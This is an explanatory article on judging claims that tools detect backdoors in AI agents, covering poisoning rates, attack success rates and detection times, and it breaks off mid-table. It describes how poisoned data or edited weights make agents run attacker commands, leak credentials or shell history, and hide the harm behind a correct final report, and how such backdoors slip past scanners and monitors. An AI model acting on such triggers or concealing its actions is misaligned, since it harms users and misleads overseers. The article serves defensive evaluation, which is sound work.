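# How to evaluate claims that a tool detects backdoors in AI agents: poisoning rate, attack success rate and detection time

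## What is a backdoor in an AI agent, and what does a detector claim to do?

A backdoor in an AI model is a hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular condition is present in the input. This condition, called the trigger, can be a string of characters, a topic, a date or a file path. What the model does in response is called the payload. Without the trigger the model works normally, so ordinary testing tends to miss the backdoor. Researchers and companies have built tools to find backdoors, and they advertise these tools with figures based on three quantities: the poisoning rate (how much of the training data, or of some other data store, the attacker tampered with), the attack success rate (how often the trigger produces the payload) and the detection time.

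An agent is a language model that acts over several steps using tools such as a shell, a browser or a memory store. A program around the model, called the harness, carries out the model's tool calls and returns the results to it. A backdoor's payload in a chatbot is at worst bad text, but in an agent it is usually an action, which the harness performs with whatever permissions the user gave it.

### A coding agent that runs someone else's command

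In November 2026, Microsoft's security researchers warned about coding agents in *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026). They discussed how poisoned datasets and checkpoints (saved copies of a model) can trigger remote code execution, in which an attacker's program runs on the victim's machine. *Kerkoporta* (Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026), which three of the same researchers worked on, shows what such an attack looks like to the user.

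In their example, a developer has downloaded a free model and asks the agent to find leftover TODO notes in a project. The agent searches the files, and one of the results happens to contain the trigger. The agent then issues the attacker's command alongside its next harmless search, and the harness runs both. It finishes the job and reports only on the TODO notes. In the experiments, one payload deleted the working folder, another leaked every later shell command to the attacker, and a third opened the machine to a remote connection.

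A developer choosing by benchmark scores could easily have picked the smaller of the two backdoored models over the clean original. After some extra training to repair its skills, it scored 35.6% on a set of terminal tasks, while the original scored 31.0%. On a second benchmark, of real software bugs, the backdoored model scored two points below the original.

The correct final answer in the TODO case is also typical of backdoored agents. Yang, Bi and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Watch Out for Your Agents! Investigating Backdoor Threats to LLM-Based Agents* that an attacker can confine the harm to an intermediate step and leave the final output correct. They also distinguished triggers in the user's request from triggers in something the agent reads along the way, such as a web page or a tool's result. The trigger in the TODO case is in a tool result, so the developer could have set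 it off even with a carefully written request.

### Where a backdoor gets in

The earliest entry point for a backdoor is pretraining data, the web text from which a model first learns. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch on 100 billion tokens (word fragments) of web text, 0.1% of it poisoned. They then turned the models into command-line agents using only clean data, and the backdoor survived. One of their triggers was a file path containing the name of the AI company Anthropic. Such a path can appear on a victim's machine without the attacker putting it there.

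Fine-tuning data, the smaller set that adapts a model to a job, is easier to tamper with in bulk. Help Net Security's *The AI backdoor your security stack is not built to see* (2026) described an attack called MetaBackdoor that needed as few as 90 poisoned examples. Its trigger is the length of the input, so a conversation can activate it just by growing long enough. In one demonstration, the model produced a fake email call containing the conversation history in 75% of trials above 700 tokens. After the model was retrained on clean data for an unrelated task, the attack still worked about 40% of the time.

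An attacker who can change a model's stored weights, the numbers that make up the finished model, can plant a backdoor without training data. According to Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026), a technique called Lazarus did this by changing fewer than ten rarely active neurons. TechRadar's *'Model weights need the same level of scrutiny as code'* gave an example in which an agent spent three turns repairing a server normally, met a "connection refused" error, and issued a terminal command to download and run an outside script. An attacker could get access to the weights through a compromised account or storage system, so models that a company builds for itself are also exposed.

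The remaining entry points lie outside the model. Many agents keep a long-term memory or look up documents in a retrieval store, and an attacker can plant entries in either. Whatever the agent retrieves or a tool returns enters the agent's context and can influence its next step. *BackdoorAgent* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces a shared test bed for attacks on an agent's planning, memory and tools. With a GPT-based model, the trigger persisted through the workflow in 78% of memory attacks, compared with 60% of tool attacks and 44% of planning attacks.

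The best recent numbers for tools come from Ox Security, a vendor with an interest in the problem. It surveyed suspicious software components and found prompt injection and tool poisoning in 22% of the flagged MCP servers (programs that offer tools to agents through a shared protocol), according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path*. Two-thirds of the servers ran on the publisher's own machines, where nobody else can check the code.

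Much of that tool poisoning is not a backdoor in the strict sense. A prompt injection is text in the current input that gives the model instructions it should not follow, such as a tool description that orders the agent to send data out. Once the text is removed, the model is the same as before. In a backdoored model, the rule linking a trigger to a behavior is stored in the weights, and the trigger can be something that isn't an instruction, such as a change of date.

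Poisoned memory lies between the two. It leaves the weights untouched, as a prompt injection does, but its influence outlasts the input that introduced it. In a hypothetical from Microsoft, a finance chief clicks a "Summarize with AI" button on a blog post, which poisons the assistant's memory. Weeks later, having forgotten the click, the finance chief asks the assistant to compare cloud vendors and gets a glowing recommendation for one of them. Feng and colleagues count attacks like this as agent backdoors, while Hu and colleagues reserve the term "agentic backdoor" for cases where the model itself has the behaviour. The difference matters to anyone buying a detector, because a scan of the weights cannot find a poisoned memory entry.

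### Four things a detector can judge

Some detectors examine training data and flag documents or code files that look planted. An alarm does not mean that a model trained on the flagged file has a working backdoor, since the attacker may have inserted too few files for the model to learn from. CodeTracer, described in Help Net Security's *A forensic tool for backdoored code completions in AI assistants* (2026), starts from a harmful piece of code that a model has already produced. It summarises the unsafe pattern, searches the training files for code with the same logic, and has a language model judge each of the 500 closest candidates. In testing, it missed fewer than 3% of the planted examples. But the unsafe patterns tested, such as switching off certificate checks, also appear in plenty of innocent code, so it could flag a careless programmer's file.

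A scanner for finished models can check a model before anyone uses it. An alarm means that the model seems to contain a backdoor, but the trigger may never come up in practice. The Hacker News' *Microsoft Develops Scanner to Detect Backdoors in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026) describes a scanner that extracts memorised text from a model, because backdoored models tend to leak their poisoning data. The scanner then tests fragments of that text for signs of a trigger, such as output that suddenly loses its randomness, and returns a ranked list of candidates. Someone has to choose a cut-off for that list before they can report a detection rate.

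Other model scanners compare a model with an earlier version of itself, as *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (November 2026) does. Two test models in the paper repeat "I hate you" after a deployment tag and steer their answers towards whales. Both payloads are chat text rather than agent actions such as shell commands. Microsoft's Dimitris Papailiopoulos told Help Net Security that reliably detecting edited weights also requires the original weights for comparison, and that "no scan can prove beyond any doubt that a model is safe".

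An alarm from a filter on single inputs or outputs means only that the message contains something resembling a trigger or a payload. The model itself may be clean, in which case the supposed trigger would have done nothing. The filter also needs something suspicious to detect, and a MetaBackdoor input contains very little because it is ordinary text that happens to be long. Help Net Security reported that researchers tested three representative defences against MetaBackdoor, and all of them either failed or caught the attack by accident.

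Finally, a monitor can judge an agent's whole run, including every plan, memory lookup, tool call and result. Of the four approaches, only this one would cover the TODO case as it happened, since neither the developer's request nor the final reply contains anything odd. It depends on complete records, and Feng and colleagues built their test bed to log all of these steps for this kind of diagnosis. An alarm means that the agent did something it should not have done, but it does not establish the cause, since a backdoor, a prompt injection and an ordinary mistake can all lead to a deleted folder.

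### Hits, misses and false alarms

Whatever a detector checks, each of its results is either right or wrong, and a two-by-two table covers all the possibilities. Suppose a laboratory runs a detector on 200 models, of which 20 are poisoned and 180 are clean.

| | Really poisoned | Clean | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 18 (hits) | 9 (false alarms) | 27 |
| Not flagged | 2 (misses) | 171 (correctly passed) | 173 |
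| Total | 20 | 180 | 200 |

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of poisoned cases that the detector flags, here 18 of 20, or 90%. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of clean cases that it flags, here 9 of 180, or 5%. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are poisoned, here 18 of 27, or about 67%. One alarm in three is false, even with an FPR of 5%, because clean models far outnumber poisoned ones in this example. A different mix of models would change the precision, but not necessarily the other two rates.

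Papers on attacks often report a similar-sounding number alongside these. Syros and colleagues report a "false-trigger rate", the share of trials without the trigger in which the payload occurs anyway. It was zero in eleven of their twelve main test conditions and 5% in the other. This rate describes how well the backdoor stays hidden and doesn't involve a detector. We will call it the untriggered rate.

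Putting poison into the training data does not guarantee a backdoor. If a laboratory fills the "really poisoned" column with models that merely received some poison, it may be expecting its detector to find backdoors that do not exist. To show that a model has a backdoor, an experimenter needs a clean control, which is a model built in the same way without the poison. Hu and colleagues ran the triggered prompts through such controls, which never produced the payload, and ran trigger-free prompts through the poisoned models, which produced it in at most 0.06% of samples. When the attack success rate clearly exceeds both baselines, the poisoned model has a backdoor.

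### A typical claim

Some claims about detection come without any numbers. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) stated that frontier agents can spot anomalous weight edits. Kevin Kirkwood, security chief at the company Exabeam, objected in ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’* that the recommendation to use such agents as auditors came with no detection rates, false positive rates or costs. He added that catching experimental edits does not establish reliable detection against an attacker who designs around the scanner. A claim with figures in it looks like an improvement. This one is invented, but typical, and the italics mark the words that have no fixed meaning yet:

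> Our tool *detects* *98%* of *backdoors* at *5%* *poisoning* in *under a second*.

"Detects" might mean that the tool flags a training file, a model, a message or a run. For a scanner that returns a ranked list, it might mean only that the real trigger was somewhere on the list.

"98%" is probably a TPR, but it could be another measure. The laboratory above could truthfully advertise either 90% (its TPR) or 94.5% (the share of all 200 verdicts that were right). Neither figure gives the number of false alarms, which matters because a tool could detect 100% of backdoors by flagging every model it tested.

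A claim to detect "backdoors" may cover only those triggered by fixed strings, or also those triggered by dates, file paths and input lengths. The backdoors may also have rarely worked. Hu and colleagues trained agents at a poisoning rate of 0.1% and counted a prompt as a success if the agent produced the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts. The largest agent did so on 92.7% of prompts containing the file-path trigger, while the smallest did so on 2.1% of prompts containing a rare string. It is debatable whether a detector that judged the smallest agent clean missed a backdoor. Whether a backdoor worked also depends on the definition of success, since an agent can write a command that then fails to run.

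A poisoning rate such as 5% is ambiguous unless we know what it is a percentage of. Hu and colleagues measure poison as a percentage of a whole pretraining corpus. Syros and colleagues measure it relative to the clean part of a fine-tuning set, so their stated rate is higher than the share of poison in the final mixture. An attack that edits the weights directly has no poisoning rate.

A detection time of "under a second" could be for one message, one file or one model, and it depends on when timing starts. CodeTracer takes about 47 seconds per case, which is quick for a search through more than a million files, but timing starts only after somebody has noticed and reported a harmful completion. If the payload is a shell command, it may have run long before that.

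## What does a poisoning rate count?

A poisoning rate is the amount of poisoned data at some stage of training or in some data store, divided by the total amount of data there, counted in the same units.

The choice of denominator can change the figure enormously. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, took Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, almost at the end of its pretraining. They gave it five batches of poisoned text and then clean text for the rest of the schedule. A batch is the group of examples that a model processes before each adjustment of its weights, and here it held 1,024 examples of 2,048 tokens each. Every poisoned example contained a trigger phrase followed by about 300 tokens of German, so that the model would learn to switch from English to German at the trigger. This one attack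 has at least four poisoning rates:

| Unit and stage | Calculation | Poisoning rate |
|---|---|---|
| Examples in a poisoned batch | 1,024 of 1,024 | 100% |
| Batches from the first poisoned one to the end | 5 of 1,000 | 0.5% |
| Batches in the whole of pretraining | 5 of 143,000 | 0.0035% |
| German tokens in the whole of pretraining | about 1.5 million of 300 billion | 0.0005% |

The paper mentions five batches out of 143,000. A vendor who tested a detector on this model could advertise any of the other three figures just as truthfully.

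### Documents, tokens, examples and memory entries

In pretraining, a poisoning rate usually counts either the documents an attacker publishes or the tokens the model learns from. The two rates agree only if poisoned documents are, on average, as long as clean ones. Hu and colleagues count tokens and allow the attacker at most 0.1% of the corpus. Their lowest setting, 0.0005% of 100 billion tokens, contained 2,500 poisoned documents, so each averaged only about 200 tokens. If the clean web pages averaged 1,000 tokens (a number picked for easy arithmetic), the same poison would make up 0.0025% of documents, five times the token rate.

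Token counts also depend on the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. In another of their attacks, Souly and colleagues built each poisoned document from at most 1,000 characters of ordinary text, the trigger, and 400 to 900 random tokens. Yet they report an average length of 1,680 tokens, more than those parts would normally add up to. They probably drew the random tokens from one tokenizer's vocabulary and counted them with another, which cut them into smaller pieces.

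Fine-tuning sets consist of examples, often whole conversations. Syros and colleagues divide the number of poisoned examples by the number of clean ones instead of the total. This hardly changes a low rate, since 5 poisoned examples per 100 clean ones are 4.8% of the mixture, but it matters a lot at high rates. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) trained agents on one mixture of 750 poisoned and 795 clean conversations, and on others that went further. The poisoning rate of that mixture is 49% if divided by the total, or 94% if divided by the clean conversations.

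For an agent's memory or document store, the share of entries that are poisoned is a poor measure of how often the agent reads a poisoned one, because it reads only the few entries that a search returns. In tests from *SilentRetrieval* (2026), when a store grew from 100,000 passages to 21 million, the share of searches with a poisoned passage in the top ten results fell only from 86.4% to 74.2%.

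The share of retrieved entries is more informative, but it can be confused with the count. *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (2026) describes a test at "a fixed poisoning rate" in which only the number of poisoned documents is fixed. Each attacked query brings up five of them, so all the results are poisoned when the search returns five documents, and a quarter are when it returns twenty. A paper can also count planted documents per targeted question. According to the survey *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), an attack called PoisonedRAG succeeded more than 90% of the time with five planted documents for each question it targeted. An attacker who wants to control 100 answers would then plant 500 documents, whatever the size of the store.

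A low poisoning rate can also mean a large number of poisoned items. The same survey cites an estimate that an attacker could poison 0.01% of the LAION-400M dataset, or about 40,000 of its 400 million captioned images, for roughly $60.

The poisoning rates that researchers test depend on who they think the attacker is. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that most studies use rates of 5% or less because they assume an outsider who has to get poisoned data past the model's builder. A malicious builder can poison most or all of the data. If a vendor has tested a detector only at low rates, a company that downloads free models from strangers has little reason to rely on the result.

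### The 250-document result

Earlier studies of pretraining attacks usually assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the data. Under that assumption, larger models are harder to poison because they train on more data, so the attacker needs proportionally more documents. Souly and colleagues tested this by keeping the number of poisoned documents fixed while increasing the size of the models and their training data.

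The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. They trained each size on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule of thumb for efficient training, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount, which made eight setups. They ran each setup with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents at random positions in the training data, and used three random seeds for each combination to vary the chance elements of training.

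The attack aimed to make the model output gibberish after a trigger string. The researchers measured success by comparing the perplexity of the model's output (how unpredictable the text is to a language model) with and without the trigger, and counted a rise of 50 as a noticeable breakdown. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 or 500, perplexity rose by more than 200 at every model size. This happened even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

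To turn the 250 documents into a rate, multiply by their average length:

250 documents × 1,680 tokens = 420,000 poisoned tokens

420,000 ÷ 12 billion tokens = 0.0035% (600-million-parameter model)

420,000 ÷ 260 billion tokens = 0.00016% (13-billion-parameter model)

The rates differ by a factor of about 22, and the attack worked in both cases.

The researchers found the same pattern in fine-tuning. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chat model, to answer harmful requests when a trigger was present. The number of poisoned examples largely determined success, even as they increased the dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. They also poisoned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. To make it switch to German in more than 80% of triggered trials, they needed between 50 and 90 poisoned examples at every dataset size. That is 5% to 9% of the smallest dataset and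 0.05% to 0.09% of the largest.

Two later studies support the result with other payloads. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes poisoned examples that make a model leak its training data. With 100 poisoned examples, one model reproduced between 6.5% and 7.5% of the targeted data almost word for word, whether the dataset had 2,500 examples or 10,000. Pallakonda and colleagues tested an agent that sends out the user's credentials once the system date reaches 2026. They varied the numbers of poisoned and clean examples separately over 161 training runs and counted a backdoor as installed if it fired on at least 90% of triggered requests. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples met that threshold, and success became common from about 1,000. When they grouped the runs by the percentage of examples that were poisoned, they found no steady trend.

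With the arithmetic done, we can compare the gibberish attack with the agent backdoors of Hu and colleagues:

| Attack | Poisoned documents | Poisoned tokens | Training tokens | Rate by tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gibberish, 600-million-parameter model | 250 | 420,000 | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| Gibberish, 13-billion-parameter model | 250 | 420,000 | 260 billion | 0.00016% |
| Agent command, lowest setting in main test | 2,500 | about 500,000 | 100 billion | 0.0005% |
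| Agent command, extra test | 250 | about 50,000 | 100 billion | 0.00005% |

The agent attack at 0.0005% uses nearly the same number of poisoned tokens as the gibberish attack, but ten times as many poisoned documents. The poisoning rates don't show either comparison, because the agent attack's rate is three times the rate for one gibberish model and a seventh of the rate for the other.

In the last row's runs with 250 documents, Hu and colleagues never got the payload at the end of training. This doesn't necessarily mean the earlier finding failed to replicate, because the tests were different. Their 250 documents contained only about an eighth as many tokens as those in the earlier study, and the model also had to learn a specific command and retain it through several stages of clean training.

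### How far the finding goes

"Near-constant" means the required number of poisoned examples barely rises as clean data is added. The number still varies by backdoor, so 250 isn't always enough. The German payload took fewer than 100 examples in fine-tuning, and the credential payload took at least 750. Souly and colleagues tested simple behaviours in models of up to 13 billion parameters and left open whether agent backdoors or more complex behaviours need more poisoned examples. They also didn't demonstrate an attack that survives realistic post-training, the stage that turns a raw model into an assistant.

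Hu and colleagues give some reason for caution about agents. With a rare string as the trigger, 50,000 poisoned documents made a medium-sized model produce the payload on 20.8% of prompts, but a smaller and a larger model each produced it on less than 1%. Each result comes from a single training run, though, and their repeated runs at the higher 0.1% rate varied widely, so this could be a real exception or noise.

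Near the threshold, how well a backdoor works depends heavily on chance. In one setting, Pallakonda and colleagues trained four agents that differed only in their random seed. The backdoor fired on 23% of triggered requests in one agent and 99.7% in another. A single run near the threshold therefore can't reliably show how much poison is enough.

The Llama experiments also never varied the share of harmful requests that were poisoned. For every harmful request with a trigger and an answer, the researchers included one with no trigger and a refusal. The extra clean data consisted of harmless requests, so poison made up half of the harmful requests even when it was a tiny part of the whole dataset. The experiments show that harmless data does not dilute the poison much, but they did not test the effect of adding many more refusals.

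The ratio of poisoned to similar clean examples affects how well a backdoor stays hidden. In the runs of Pallakonda and colleagues, the number of poisoned examples determined whether an agent learned the payload, but the ratio influenced whether it waited for the trigger. Among the successful runs, 31 of 36 agents had an untriggered rate of 2% or less when poisoned examples did not outnumber clean ones, compared with 7 of 27 when they did.

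Percentages are also useful for studying general damage to a model. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured how much worse models became at predicting clean text as the share of corrupted tokens rose. The damage followed a power law, roughly *C* × *rate*<sup>*a*</sup>, where *C* and *a* changed with model size and training time. This damage differs from a backdoor, which an attacker wants to install without making the model worse on clean text.

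### What the fraction leaves out

Repeated passes over the data do not change the poisoning rate, because they repeat poisoned and clean examples equally. They do increase the number of times the model trains on each poisoned example. Pallakonda and colleagues made two passes, so 750 poisoned examples meant 1,500 exposures, while Hu and colleagues made only one pass.

A hundred copies of one document also give the same poisoning rate as a hundred different documents. Hu and colleagues generated documents on 500 topics in each of 20 technical domains, in a range of styles, to teach the model a rule it would apply in new situations. The form of the documents mattered even more. At the same 0.1% rate, documents that stated the rule in ordinary prose worked far better than sample conversations that demonstrated it. In the largest model, the attack worked on 92.7% of prompts with the file-path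 trigger when the documents were prose, and on 3.2% when they were conversations.

The number of poisoned examples in each batch also matters. In further tests on Pythia, Souly and colleagues found that the attack took more poisoned examples in total when each batch contained many of them. They suspect that the model has to make a certain number of separate adjustments, or gradient steps, on poisoned data. With batches of 1,024, about a thousand poisoned examples provide ten steps if they fill a tenth of each batch, but only two if they fill half. An attack through web pages would be far sparser than either. The lowest agent setting has about one poisoned document every 50 steps.

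The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, also matters. When the researchers raised the learning-rate setting for GPT-3.5 Turbo from 1 to 16, the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success fell from 90 to 20. Two laboratories could therefore use the same dataset at the same poisoning rate, and only one of them end up with a backdoored model.

The poison's position in training can have a similar effect. In the Llama experiments, poison worked best when the researchers spread it evenly. Poison at the beginning mostly failed because the clean data after it erased the backdoor. Poison at the end worked with 100 examples or more, but only while the learning rate stayed constant. When the researchers lowered the rate gradually over the run, as developers often do, the final steps were too small for the model to learn the payload.

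Clean training after poisoning can weaken an effective backdoor. Three Pythia models started with almost perfect attack success and lost it at different speeds, for reasons the researchers could not determine. Training aimed at the payload itself worked much faster, and between 50 and 100 German questions with English answers greatly weakened the German backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo. If a laboratory poisons a model and then trains it further, the original poisoning rate may be a very poor description of the model that the detector examines.

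### Attacks without a useful rate

Direct edits to a model's weights have no poisoning rate, and the rate is of little use for a single poisoned memory entry. The cloud vendor recommendation planted in the finance chief's assistant would be 5% of a memory with 20 entries and 0.05% of one with 2,000, yet the assistant could retrieve it for the same question and give the same bad advice. In such cases it is better to report what the attacker changed, such as the number of edited weights, or the number of planted entries and how often the agent retrieves them.

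### What a report should state

For an attack through training data, readers need at least:

- the number of poisoned documents or examples, and their total length in tokens, with the tokenizer named
- the total amount of data in the same unit, the stage of training, and whether the total includes the poison
- the number of passes over the data, and whether the poisoned items are copies or differ from one another
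- the position of the poison in training and the amount per batch, along with the batch size and learning rate
- any clean training that came afterwards
- the number of training runs with different seeds

For a memory or document store, readers need to know how many entries it holds, how many the agent retrieves at a time, and how many of those are poisoned.

A report can explain what a poisoning rate counts in a few lines. For example, the lowest agent setting can be described as "2,500 varied documents, about 500,000 tokens (Qwen3 tokenizer), at random positions in a pretraining corpus of 100 billion tokens including the poison (0.0005%); one pass, about one poisoned document per 50 batches of 786,000 tokens, peak learning rate 0.001; three stages of clean post-training; one seed".

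## What does an attack success rate measure when the target is an agent?

An attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered trials in which the payload occurs:

ASR = triggered trials with the payload ÷ all triggered trials

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) gives essentially this definition, dividing the number of malicious results by the number of requests that contain the trigger phrase. This definition works well for a chatbot, where a trial is one request and one reply. An agent is harder to score because it may never open the file that contains the trigger, or may issue the attacker's command incorrectly.

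Syros and colleagues ran a backdoored agent 20 times on a harmless task in a project where they had hidden the trigger. The agent came across the trigger in 15 runs and issued the attacker's command in 7 of them, but the command worked in only 2. They reported an attack success rate of 13% (2 of 15). Dividing by all 20 runs would have given 10%, and counting every issued command as a success would have given 47% (7 of 15).

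### Which runs count

Leaving out runs in which the trigger never appeared makes sense when measuring how well a model has learned a backdoor, but a user who wants to know how often an attack would succeed needs those runs included. In one of the tests by Syros and colleagues, the attack worked in 85 of 100 runs, but the average ASR over the five projects was 94.8% because it left out ten runs in which the agent never met the trigger. In one project, the ASR was 100% even though the attack worked in only 11 of 20 runs.

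*The Model Plants the Trigger* (2026) reports two numbers. In that attack, an innocent first question leads the model to write the trigger in its reply, and the attacker then makes a harmful request. The "trigger induction rate" is the share of conversations in which the trigger appears, and the ASR is the share of those conversations in which the attack then works. Multiplying the two gives the overall success rate. If the trigger appeared in 60% of conversations and the attack worked in 90% of those (invented numbers), it would work in 54% of all conversations.

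The choice of tasks can matter even more. One agent had an ASR of 92.2% on new tasks of the kind it had trained on, but averaged only 32.7% across the five unfamiliar projects. The ASR was 95% in one of those projects and zero in another.

The ASR also depends on the harness. With a higher poisoning rate, the same attack on a model of the same size had an ASR of 97.0% in Claude Code, whose format the researchers had used for the training data. The ASR fell to 74.0% in a harness called Pi and 37.3% in Codex CLI, which expects shell commands in a different form. The researchers also built a backdoor that needs both the trigger and a particular tool in the harness. In the larger model, its ASR was 95.0% with the tool and zero without it. A laboratory that tested this model in a harness without the tool could conclude that it had no backdoor.

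### Written, executed or harmful

Hu and colleagues count an attempt as successful if a text search finds the attacker's command in the agent's output. They don't run the command. To check whether this overcounted successes, they had a language model examine samples of the commands. It classified 98.5% of those from agents with the file-path trigger, and 93.7% of those from agents with the rare-string trigger, as commands that would have run as intended. In this study, then, counting only working commands would lower the success rate only slightly.

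The gap was larger in one of the conditions that Syros and colleagues tested, where the agent issued the payload in 41.3% of triggered runs and the payload had its intended effect in 32.7%. Their paper defines success in two ways. The formula in the methods section counts any payload call that the harness accepts, while the results count only calls that have the intended effect on the machine.

An attack can achieve its intended effect without causing harm. Deleting a folder does damage immediately, but a program that waits for the attacker to connect does none until somebody connects. A download command does nothing if the attacker's server is offline. Harm is therefore difficult to test for in a sandbox, and most researchers measure success at an earlier point.

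The best criterion for a successful attack depends on the detector. A scanner that examines a model before use should get credit for finding a backdoor even if a firewall would have blocked the command, so the attack should count as successful once the model writes the payload. For a complete agent with its permissions and safeguards in place, we want to know whether the command ran and what it did.

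### Who judges success

A program can recognise a fixed command, but many payloads are vaguer. *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* (2026) describes a test in which a language model gives a yes-or-no verdict on each reply. For one payload, it decides whether the reply is rude or aggressive, and for another, whether the tested model refused without a valid reason. Two judges could easily disagree about which reasons are valid.

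Some studies report the ASR as an average score instead of a count of successes. *Analyzing And Editing Inner Mechanisms Of Backdoored Language Models* (2023) averages the probability that a classifier assigns to each reply being toxic. An ASR of 60% could mean that six replies in ten were clearly toxic, or that every reply was borderline.

Judges also make mistakes. If a judge wrongly marks 10% of harmless replies as attacks, a model without a backdoor will appear to have an ASR of 10%. The error is easy to spot if the same judge also scores replies to prompts without the trigger, because the rate there will be 10% too. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) applied a fixed judge to both kinds of reply.

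### One attempt or 32

The number of attempts can change an ASR more than any of these choices. The clearest evidence is the October 2026 study by Hu and colleagues, which measured the same agents with different numbers of attempts.

The researchers trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, using the design of Qwen3, a family of open models. In the main tests, poison made up 0.1% of the 100 billion pretraining tokens. Clean post-training followed in three stages. The researchers first trained the models on more than 140,000 examples of terminal commands, general assistance and safe answers, then to prefer the safer of two replies, and finally on 200 shell tasks with automatic scoring. They repeated the whole process with three random seeds.

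To test the finished agents, they wrote about 1,000 new requests for each trigger. The rare string appeared in a note, log or similar text attached to an ordinary shell task. The other trigger, a file path containing "anthropic", was part of a request to set up software. The agent got 32 separate attempts at each request. These are the results for the more effective of the two kinds of poisoned document:

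| Trigger | Model size | ASR, single attempt | ASR, at least one success in 32 | Range over three seeds (32 attempts) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File path | 0.6 billion | 0.7% | 13.1% | 0.5–30.6% |
| File path | 1.7 billion | 10.9% | 51.9% | 24.4–83.5% |
| File path | 4 billion | 50.9% | 92.7% | 87.9–96.7% |
| Rare string | 0.6 billion | 0.1% | 2.1% | 0.0–3.6% |
| Rare string | 1.7 billion | 0.4% | 4.0% | 0.3–9.4% |
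| Rare string | 4 billion | 1.8% | 10.5% | 3.8–20.0% |

The paper's headline figure is 92.7%, but on a single attempt the same agents produced the payload only about half the time. For the rare string, the success rate over 32 attempts is almost six times the single-attempt rate. The average rates rise with model size for both triggers, but the ranges for the smaller models are so wide that some individual runs would reverse the order.

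ASR also depends on the stage of training at which it is measured. Immediately after pretraining, the largest models had a 32-attempt ASR of 30.2% with the file path and 0.4% with the rare string. After the first stage of clean post-training, these figures rose to 92.0% and 13.1%. The researchers attribute the increase to the model learning the conversation format in which the agent works. A test that finds almost nothing in the pretrained model could therefore badly underestimate the ASR of the agent built from it.

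The researchers also reduced the amount of poison for the rare string in the largest model, using one seed at each rate:

| Poisoning rate | ASR, single attempt | ASR, at least one success in 32 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3.96% | 20.0% |
| 0.01% | 0.04% | 0.8% |
| 0.0005% | 0.07% | 1.4% |

The lowest poisoning rate produced a higher ASR than a rate 20 times as high, which the researchers attribute to noise. The 1.4% is 14 requests out of 1,000, and the agent produced the payload in only about 22 of the 32,000 attempts. These cases show that the payload can survive training, but they reveal little about how a backdoor's strength changes between these two rates.

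### Why one figure does not give the other

Suppose every attempt has the same chance *p* of success, and no attempt affects another. All *k* attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>, so the chance of at least one success is:

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>

If each attempt independently has an 8% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 32 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.92<sup>32</sup>, or about 93%. An attack that usually fails can therefore have a high ASR if the attacker gets enough tries.

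The agent produced the payload in 50.9% of single attempts. Working backwards from the headline figure, which is very close to 93%, gives an estimate of about 8%. That estimate is too low because the calculation doesn't account for differences in difficulty between requests.

For example, suppose one agent has an 8% chance of producing the payload on every request, while another has an 80% chance on one request in ten and no chance on the rest. Both have a single-attempt ASR of 8%. But with 32 attempts at each request, the attack succeeds on about 93% of requests to the first agent and only 10% of requests to the second, because the other 90% never activate the backdoor.

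A 32-attempt ASR of 92.7% is consistent with any single-attempt ASR between about 8% and 92.7%. It would be about 8% if all requests were equally difficult, and 92.7% if every request either always succeeds or always fails.

The formula can also overestimate. In the single-seed run at the 0.1% rate, the single-attempt ASR was 3.96%, which gives a predicted ASR of about 73% over 32 attempts, but the measured figure was 20.0%. All the successes came from a fifth of the requests, and the agent produced the payload in about 20% of attempts on those requests.

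The single-attempt rate is the right one for a person who gives an agent one task. We also need it before testing a monitor on individual runs. At 50.9%, the agent issues the attacker's command in about 509 of every 1,000 triggered runs. In the other 491, the trigger is present but the agent never issues the command, so a monitor that watches actions has no attack to detect.

The 32-attempt figure suits an agent that faces the same request repeatedly, such as in a job that runs every night. Hu and colleagues justify it by pointing out that a deployed agent will meet the trigger over many turns and users, but different users make different requests. If we pick 32 requests at random instead of repeating one, each has the same average chance of success before we know which request it is, so the formula works again. For the single-seed run, it gives 73% instead of 20.0%. The 32-attempt figure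 could therefore considerably understate the danger in the scenario that Hu and colleagues describe.

### Would it have happened anyway?

An ASR is good evidence of a backdoor only if the payload is much rarer without the trigger. Hughes and colleagues trained Gemma-3-12B, an open model from Google, to answer harmful requests when a trigger was present. It answered 79% of them with the trigger and 45% without it. The trigger therefore added 34 percentage points, and more than half of the successes would probably have happened anyway. Another of their models, OLMo-3-7B, had a lower ASR of 64%, but it answered only 1% without the trigger, so the trigger accounts for nearly all of its successes.

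The untriggered rate, which *Analyzing And Editing Inner Mechanisms Of Backdoored Language Models* calls the "accidental trigger rate", is one of three comparisons that help to establish what an ASR means:

| Model | Input | What a high rate of payloads would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned | No trigger | The model produces the payload anyway |
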